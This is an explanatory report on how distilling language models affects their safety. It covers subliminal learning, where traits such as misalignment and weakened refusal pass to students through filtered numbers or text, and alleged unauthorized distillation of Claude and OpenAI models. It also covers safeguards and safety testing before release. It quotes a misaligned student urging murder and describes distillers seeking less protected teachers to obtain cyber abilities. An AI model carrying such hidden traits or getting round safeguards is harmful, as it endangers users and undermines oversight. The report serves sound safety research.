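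What DeepSeek left out of their training therefore best explains the low safety of R1's smaller students. It is less certain that the same methods would restore refusals that distillation has removed, because none of these projects trained R1's 70B student, which had safety training before it was distilled.

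## Whether traits absent from the training text pass to the student

A student can copy refusals that appear in its training text, but some traits also pass to the student through text that never displays them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Nature* in April 2026 and called it subliminal learning. If refusal passed this way, a teacher could make its students safer or less safe through mathematics problems alone, depending on how cautious the teacher was.

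### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment used copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, which told it to love owls.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining numbers.
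5. They asked this student for its favorite animal, without mentioning owls.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students trained on numbers written by a teacher with a favorite animal or tree named that favorite more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favorite, named it 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

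Harmful traits passed too. The researchers had a misaligned teacher write number sequences, removed numbers with negative associations, and trained a student on the rest. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes some of the student's answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity. It also advised a user who was tired of her husband to kill him. Neither article reports how often the student gave such answers.

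The numbers don't seem to contain a simple code for the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling them destroys the effect. The effect also depends on the student model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network has a few extra outputs that don't correspond to anything. The teacher is trained to classify digits. The student starts from the same random weights and is trained only on images of noise, to match the teacher's extra outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this experiment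 100 times, and the students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The explanation is geometric. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by Δ from the shared start. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output the student copies would change with each weight. For a small move, the teacher's copied outputs change by about JΔ. A student at the same starting point that tries to close this gap takes a step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's move is

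Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. If the teacher's step changed the copied outputs at all, the student steps partly in the teacher's direction. If the teacher took one small step that improved its digit reading, the student's step also improves its own, or at least doesn't harm it.

A hypothetical network with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this works. Its number output is w₁ + w₂ and its owl output is w₁. Training the teacher to raise its owl output to 1 moves w₁ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. Training a student to match only the number output raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, so its owl output rises to 0.5. If the student were an unrelated model whose owl output was w₁ − w₂, the same training would leave that output at 0.

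This argument covers only a small first step. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned, and in their tests transfer weakened once the teacher had moved very far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora measured the alignment throughout training and found it positive on 78% of steps but extremely weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. This small bias, repeated over many steps, was evidently enough for transfer, because when they removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

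Starting from the teacher's initial weights isn't enough for a student to pick up a trait, because the outputs it copies must also reflect that trait. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing while still reading digits correctly. The students started from the weights the teachers had before this training and copied only the digit outputs on pictures of digits. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on essentially none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler kind passed on about 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. Ordinary mathematics text might similarly reveal little about how a teacher handles dangerous requests.

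### Steering vectors

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a more specific explanation for language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behavior in a particular way. Blank and colleagues computed one for each teacher by averaging its activations under a prompt such as "You love cats" and subtracting its average activations under a neutral prompt, much as others compute the refusal direction. For each student, they subtracted its activations before training from its activations after training.

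The student's vector ended up pointing in a similar direction to the teacher's. To test whether this caused the transfer, the researchers kept the cat prompt but removed the teacher's vector from its activations while it wrote its numbers. This eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of its new preference, but not all of it.

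On this account, adding the cat vector to a model also slightly changes which numbers it chooses. A student trained on those numbers can match them better by learning the same vector, and so picks up the preference for cats. The vector affects numbers differently in other models. Blank and colleagues found that vectors from OLMo, an open model, made text from a Qwen teacher no easier to predict and made the teacher's numbers harder to predict.

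It also helps predict which traits will fail to pass. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen, four had vectors that never made the model name the animal, and no student acquired a preference for any of those four animals.

Blank and colleagues also found that when they updated all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, none of three models gained a preference beyond what it already had. Most of the evidence on subliminal learning in open models comes from LoRA, so it may not apply to developers who train every weight.

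A single vector doesn't explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions, none of them about counting or spelling. A fresh copy trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. Training only the attention layers of both teacher and student raised the student's score to 59.8%. The best single vector reached 48.8%. On counts above ten, which were outside the vector's training range, it got no answers right, while the best student got 11.1% right.

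More complicated behavior can also pass to the student. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of such prompts. Students trained on these teachers' number sequences did so for 23.5%, and never answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name. In another test, a teacher steered to cheat at chess wrote number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

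Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Transferring the French habit through written text alone took 4.5 million number sequences, and the habit peaked at 17.0%. The letter-counting skill passed through written text, but only to a copy of the same model. NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control's.

### Measured transfer of weakened refusal

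In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether weakened refusal passes from teacher to student. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as the teacher of a copy of itself. To weaken a teacher's refusal by a chosen amount, they subtracted a multiple of its refusal direction from its activations. The teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the student trained on the answers with a form of LoRA. A control student trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts.

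They measured transfer as a ratio:

transfer ratio = (student's attack success rate − control student's) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's)

A ratio of 0 means none of the weakness passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. The table gives attack success rates on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The top row shows the unaltered teachers and the control students.

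| Strength of weakening | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Qwen ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Llama ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

Qwen students became less safe as soon as their teacher had weakened noticeably, while Llama students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly everything. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training is harder to undo, but they didn't test this. The strongest setting made 19% of the Llama teacher's test responses incoherent, so the 0.25 ratio is more reliable than the 0.32. With 100 requests, the true value of the largest student rate, 60%, could plausibly be between 50% and 69%.

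Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have caused the losses, since the control students trained on the same prompts and hardly changed. But some of the traits that passed to the students may have been visible in the training text. These teachers wrote full answers to ordinary questions, and a model steered away from refusing may also hedge less or agree more readily when the question is harmless, which a student could learn from the text.

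The small amount of data supports the same conclusion. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* that demonstrations of subliminal learning typically need tens of thousands of examples, and these students had at most 1,000. König and colleagues also didn't test teachers steered in random directions, so their result doesn't show whether any disturbance of this size would weaken a student's refusals. Their result is still a practical warning, because a developer who checked the training data for harmful content would have found nothing to remove.

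### Uneven results in other models

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, and added Mistral's Ministral 8B. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, of which the researchers kept 10,000 for training. They also tried actors and politicians as the favorites, and chess moves in place of numbers.

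The effect was large in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favorite politician 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals, and preferences passed better through numbers than through chess moves. However, Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

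Qwen normally declined 20% to 25% of questions about its favorite politician, but students whose teachers loved a particular politician declined fewer. Training on numbers that contained no reference to this preference therefore also weakened a mild form of refusal. The students may have declined less often simply because they had a favorite to name, so this is weak evidence about refusal of dangerous requests.

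Training data can carry a trait even when the student shows no effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that best explained a set of number sequences. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method identified the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. In some other cases, it recovered the trait from data that had not changed the student. Changing the training method, for example by updating only the weights that represent individual tokens, brought out the preference in models that had seemed immune. Ministral's apparent resistance might likewise depend on how the researchers trained it.

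Preferences can also pass through reasoning traces, the kind of text used to train R1's students. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) had teacher models that preferred a particular animal solve school mathematics problems, then removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. They trained five small models, each on solutions from copies of itself. The probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Most of the increase came from Gemma, where the probability rose by 13.3 points.

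Penalizing the student for drifting from its starting checkpoint early in training cut the average rise to 0.9 points and kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics. The same method only delayed the transfer in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, so it isn't a dependable safeguard.

### Transfer between unrelated models

Broader prompts can carry a preference from one model family to another. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom and to answer 52,000 everyday instructions concisely. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target or in which a judge model detected favorable feeling toward it. Then they trained students from several model families and asked each one 50 questions about its favorites, such as its favorite country.

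These are the rates at which GPT-4.1 named the target after training on text from Google's Gemma 3. Students trained on ordinary concise answers almost never named the target.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Filtered by a judge that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
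| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

Other students trained on Gemma's pro-Reagan text varied widely in how often they named Reagan. Qwen3-14B did so 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 74%, and the newer Gemma 4 only 6%.

A shared starting point can't explain these results. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from similar pretraining text, so a slight slant in wording carries much the same meaning across models. Their pro-UK data fits this explanation. One list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. The first filters missed it, but the better-informed judge caught it. The effect also survives paraphrasing, whereas number sequences lose theirs when shuffled, which suggests that the trait passes through meaning rather than through patterns specific to one model.

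The type of prompt made a large difference. A Gemma student named Catholicism more than half the time with 5,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time with the same number of moderately open-ended prompts. A teacher's leanings can affect a story more than the answer to a sum.

### Consequences for small students

R1's six students started from different models than R1 did, so the kind of transfer seen with number sequences probably contributed little to their behavior. Transfer through wording is more plausible, but the students' training text was mostly mathematics and code, which offer little opportunity for it, though the general samples offer more. For the same reasons, an outsider who distills a closed frontier model into an unrelated small one is less likely to pick up hidden traits than a developer who trains one version of a model on the output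 of another.

Even within a model family, a small student usually can't start with the same weights as its teacher, because it has fewer of them. Results from students that began as identical copies of their teachers may therefore overstate the risk for an ordinary small model in the same family. However, Kitkana and Arora note that developers often derive a student's initial weights from the teacher's, which restores some of the conditions for transfer.

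Small models may also be less susceptible to picking up these traits. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' number experiments, the average rise was 9.1 points for the 7B Qwen, 3.4 for the 3B and zero for the 1.5B. Draganov and colleagues found that more of their 30 target figures gained favor in a 27B Gemma than in the 12B and 4B versions. But the 4B Gemma showed the largest effect from reasoning traces, so small size does not reliably protect a model.

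None of this shows that a safe teacher passes on robust refusal. The geometric argument applies equally to good and bad traits, but König and colleagues weakened refusal and never strengthened it. Their control students kept nearly all of their refusals after training on harmless answers from their own model, but those students could already refuse, so training preserved the behavior rather than transferring it.

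Robust refusal is also harder to transfer than a general willingness to comply, because the student has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The French habit is the closest parallel because it also depends on the prompt, and students learned only about a quarter of it under favorable conditions. To test directly whether refusal transfers, researchers could have a model with strong refusals write harmless text, train a copy of that model with its refusals removed on the text, and then measure both refusal and over-refusal.

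## How the result depends on who distills the model

Whoever distills a model chooses the starting checkpoint, the prompts for the teacher, and any later training. They also decide whether to test the student's safety before releasing it. A company distilling its own flagship model is in a different position from one copying a rival's model without permission, and both have more resources than a small group that publishes a model trained on someone else's reasoning traces.

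### Shrinking a company's own model

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, authorized distillation like this can use the teacher model's probabilities or even its internal activations, while an unauthorized distiller often gets only the teacher's outputs.

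This access can help preserve refusals if the developer uses it on harmful prompts as well as ordinary ones, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did. The flagship's owner can also start the student from a checkpoint that already refuses harmful prompts, reuse the flagship's safety data, and give the student more safety training afterwards.

Budathoki and colleagues' experiments with Llama, Gemma and Qwen showed that a student that gets none of this isn't safe just because its teacher comes from the same family. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from larger Qwen3 models, and before Lee, Park and colleagues retrained it, its combined safety score was much better than those of R1's Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students. All three learned to reason from a stronger model, so a small model trained this way isn't necessarily as unsafe as R1's students. But Alibaba also used a newer starting checkpoint and a different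 recipe, and we can't tell from the scores which of these made the difference.

Distilling its own model doesn't guarantee a company a safe student. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmlessness but gave no such training to the six smaller models it distilled from R1. It wanted to show what distillation could do by itself, though, so these models may not be typical of small models that a company prepares for customers.

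The flagship's safety results are a poor substitute for testing the small model. Some of the flagship's measured safety may come from filters on the company's servers, as some of R1's did. The Forum lists the ability to run on a user's own device as one advantage of small distilled models. A model on a laptop runs without the server's filters. The developer can ship a filter with the model, but the user may be able to turn it off.

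A useful model card would therefore give the small model's own scores, measured without filters, and describe any safety training that followed distillation. Without that description, readers can't tell from a good score whether the refusals came from the starting checkpoint, the teacher's text or a later stage, and another developer who copied only the distillation step could get a much less safe model.

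### Evidence of unauthorized copying

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusation to Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. These are the numbers of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each company, where it gave one:

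| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The counts measure how much the companies used Claude, not how much of Claude's text went into training a student model. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

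Anthropic supported its February accusations by citing network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations from other companies. It said metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

Anthropic also says that Claude's reasoning helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, a small Qwen model distilled from one of these flagships could learn skills that the flagship had learned from Claude, so the distinction between distilling within a model family and copying a rival isn't always clear.

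OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide from users. Suspicious users numbered 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. The company attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution. OpenAI said it was withholding further information for security reasons.

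Some of the evidence comes from outside the two companies. The Stack's *Stolen valor* covers a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions. Their results suggest that Moonshot may have found a way to get hidden reasoning from leading US models. The results also implicate Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

The sharpest public argument has been over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

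华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied jokingly. Xia said that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in a record 15 days.

This is a good reply to the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable, but a weaker one to the idea that Moonshot added some of Fable's outputs late in training, because fine-tuning can take far less time than building a model. It also doesn't cover older Claude models. In its September account, Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at the Opus models and names only Zhipu as having targeted Fable.

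Independent researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some also pointed to K3's technical innovations. Those innovations suggest that K3 is not merely a copy, though a company can design a new model and still train it partly on a rival's text.

### How much copying adds

Even if the accusations are correct, it is hard to say how much the copied text improved the models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the threat justifies government action but concedes that analysts can't measure the gain directly. To do so, they would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. They have neither the companies' models nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of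 millions of dollars.

It is hard to tell what distillation transferred by comparing finished models. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, which may be the easiest skills to copy. But Chinese companies may also have put most of their effort into these skills because customers find them useful.

CNAS therefore relies partly on the volume of text. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the whole fine-tuning dataset for R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says the copied text would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if the three companies split it.

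The companies got very unequal shares of the text, and MiniMax got most of it. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of average length, it got between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. An equal split would have given each company 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset. In the September figures, DeepSeek has about 80 times as many exchanges as in the February figures.

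Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they commit to new restrictions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise treats the size of the benefit as the core question. The benefit probably varies by company, because some of the accused companies already had strong models, and in the controlled experiments on mathematics, a student gained a lot only when its teacher was much more capable than the student could become by itself.

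许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that in a test by Anthropic, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. This agrees with OpenAI's trace experiment in cybersecurity, where students also learned more from exact traces than from summaries. The 71.8% score suggests that a distiller can still learn a lot when the traces are hidden, but it isn't possible to say how much without the student's score before training.

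Both companies say they have made copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), an October update, gives early evidence that new defenses cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. The remaining data might still be enough to train a student model. As a rough guide, 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train all of R1's students.

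OpenAI reports a bigger improvement on an internal test, in which attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers use that reasoning to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong. If that is right, this defense against unsafe copies creates a safety problem of its own by making the original model harder to supervise.

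### Whether the copies lost the safeguards

None of this evidence of copying shows what happened to the teacher's safety behavior. Anthropic's wording on this has changed. In February, it predicted that models built this way were "unlikely to retain those safeguards". In September, it said flatly that the safeguards "do not transfer". In its October update, it said that distilled models have in practice come out "without proportionally robust safeguards".

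The October wording is a claim about companies more than about distillation. A company could copy Claude's abilities and then do its own safety training, or train a model without copying and release it with no safeguards. Neither the February post nor the September account of distillation gives a refusal rate for any of the accused companies' models.

The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same argument. It says that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training, though it offers no measurements. OpenAI used a similar argument in November to explain its mass bans of suspicious accounts, which reached tens of thousands in some weeks. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, OpenAI worries that the copier gets the abilities without the expensive guardrails.

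The word "safeguards" covers two kinds of protection. Some of Claude's protection is outside the model, in identity checks, account bans and classifiers that block requests. Distillation can't copy these, for the same reason R1's students couldn't inherit DeepSeek's filter. But Claude's trained refusals appear in its text, so a student could learn them if the copier collected enough of them.

The companies that distilled Claude probably didn't try to copy its safety behavior. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, and even a very cautious teacher model would have little reason to refuse harmless prompts on those subjects. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, apparently to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics, a content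 policy that wasn't Claude's.

Some refusals may have ended up in the training data by accident. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. Some of those requests were presumably harmful. Even a few refusals could matter, as the experiment with R1's stock answers about Taiwan showed. But a developer collecting useful answers has a reason to discard refusals, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the saved answers included any.

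Someone distilling a careful teacher model can lose its safety behavior even if they collect its answers to harmful requests, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues found with o1-mini. Keeping only the plain refusals may prevent this.

CNAS is mainly concerned with the Chinese military and security services, which already use models from DeepSeek and other companies. A government that has a model's weights, or influence over its developer, could have the refusals removed, so CNAS's argument would hold even if the distilled copies had kept every refusal.

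### Safeguards that limit what a student can learn

A teacher's safeguards may also keep some hazardous ability from reaching the student. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was far behind leading US models at exploiting software flaws in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had turned off the US models' system-level safeguards for the test, which revealed abilities that the public can hardly reach.

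The Decoder suggests distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of such attacks. K3 could then match Western models on standard tests without learning their advanced attack skills.

Anthropic describes a similar case at Zhipu, where employees first tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, which has stronger safeguards in this area. They gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model, both of which they judged less well protected. Blocking answers therefore seems to have some effect, though a distiller can look for a less protected teacher model.

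This doesn't settle why K3 was behind, because it may be worse at these tasks for reasons unconnected with Claude, and the extent of Moonshot's copying is disputed. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. The two findings are compatible if better general reasoning gives a distilled model some ability at these tasks and the blocked answers would have given it more.

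The institute compared the models' abilities, so its results can't show whether K3 refuses less than Claude. To test that, an evaluator would give recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models the same harmful requests as Claude, without any filters, and use the same judge for all of them. A low refusal rate could still mean either that copying weakened refusals a company had trained into its model, or that the company never trained them in. Only the companies could tell which happened, by comparing each model with its checkpoint from before training on the copied data.

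These DeepSeek and Moonshot models are large, so they are only indirect evidence about small ones, but they matter more as teachers. Aneesh and colleagues have already used Kimi K3 to teach chemistry to Qwen3-8B, and anyone can download an open-weight model and do the same in another subject. Similarly, CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an ability from an American model, others can distill it from that developer's model without using the original. At each step, the new developer has to decide again whether to include refusals in the training data.

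### Small models from research groups and individuals

The best measurements of small models distilled by outsiders are of OpenThinker and s1.1, which research groups made from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Zhao and colleagues found that these models refused at most about half as many direct harmful requests as the Qwen2.5 models they were made from.

These losses of safety behavior are real, unlike most of the apparent losses in the small models DeepSeek distilled from R1. A group without the money to train an assistant from scratch has good reason to start from an instruction-tuned model, which already follows instructions and usually refuses harmful ones. Distillation can then remove more safety behavior than it could from the base models DeepSeek started with.

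The s1.1 models trained on about 1,000 solutions, so a group can weaken a model's refusals with a dataset it can assemble quickly. The traces don't need to contain anything harmful, and a group that tests only mathematics and coding will see only that the model improved.

Fixing the problem may be about as cheap. A small group could mix a set like STAR-1, which has 1,000 safety examples, into its reasoning data or train on it afterwards. It would then have to check whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

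The limited evidence on this kind of model comes from a few research projects that all used R1 as the teacher. It doesn't cover small models that hobbyists trained on traces from Claude or GPT, which could turn out differently. The developers of closed models show users summaries instead of full reasoning, and a student trained on this shorter text might lose fewer refusals or learn less. A hobbyist might also start with a model whose refusals someone had already removed.

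The teacher's name is a poor guide to a distilled model's safety. Someone choosing a distilled model needs to know which checkpoint it started from, whether its training data included harmful requests, and how the finished model scored on a safety test. If the publisher reports only mathematics and coding scores, it is reasonable to assume that distillation weakened the model's refusals.

### Testing small open weights before release

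A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, so it has to find problems before release. The basic test compares the small model with its starting checkpoint. If that checkpoint is a base model, the developer can also compare the small model with an instruction-tuned model of similar size, which is what users would otherwise download.

The developer also has to test the settings that users can change, because refusals can depend on the chat markers and on whether the model reasons before it answers. Testing in only one language can also give misleading results, as it did for the 70B model distilled from R1. For a reasoning model, the judge should score the reasoning trace as well as the answer.

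A few dozen requests aren't enough. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of requests, the chance of seeing none in n independent requests is

(1 − p)^n

If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, a developer needs to test 299 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A developer who tests 100 requests and finds no harmful answers can't rule out a rate of almost 3%. Comparing two models takes more requests. With 200 for each, an increase in the attack success rate from 5% to 10% is barely distinguishable from chance.

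The same test should include harmless requests that contain alarming words. Without them, RealSafe-R1's 7B model would have looked like a complete success on direct requests, even though it severely over-refuses.

Refusal scores measure how a model behaves as released, but users can undo refusal training in open weights with further fine-tuning, a weakness discussed in *Illusory Safety* (2025). To estimate what a determined person could do, the developer has to measure the model's hazardous ability without refusals, using a helpful-only version like the "railfree" model that outside testers received for SecureBio's report.

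That version should also get some extra training before the test. In OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment, one student could do almost nothing on SEC-bench Pro until it received a little reinforcement learning, so an earlier test would have badly understated the risk. The test should require the model to carry out tasks, because multiple-choice questions such as WMDP's mostly measure recall.

The results are most informative when compared with models people can already download, which is how Meta assessed Code World Model. A small model is most fairly compared with public models that run on the same hardware, because someone with one computer may be unable to run a large model. If the helpful-only student is no more capable than those public models, releasing it adds little risk, and the refusal tests mainly show how it will respond to ordinary users. If it is much more capable, stronger refusals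 won't be enough, and the developer would have to reduce the capability itself or keep the weights private.
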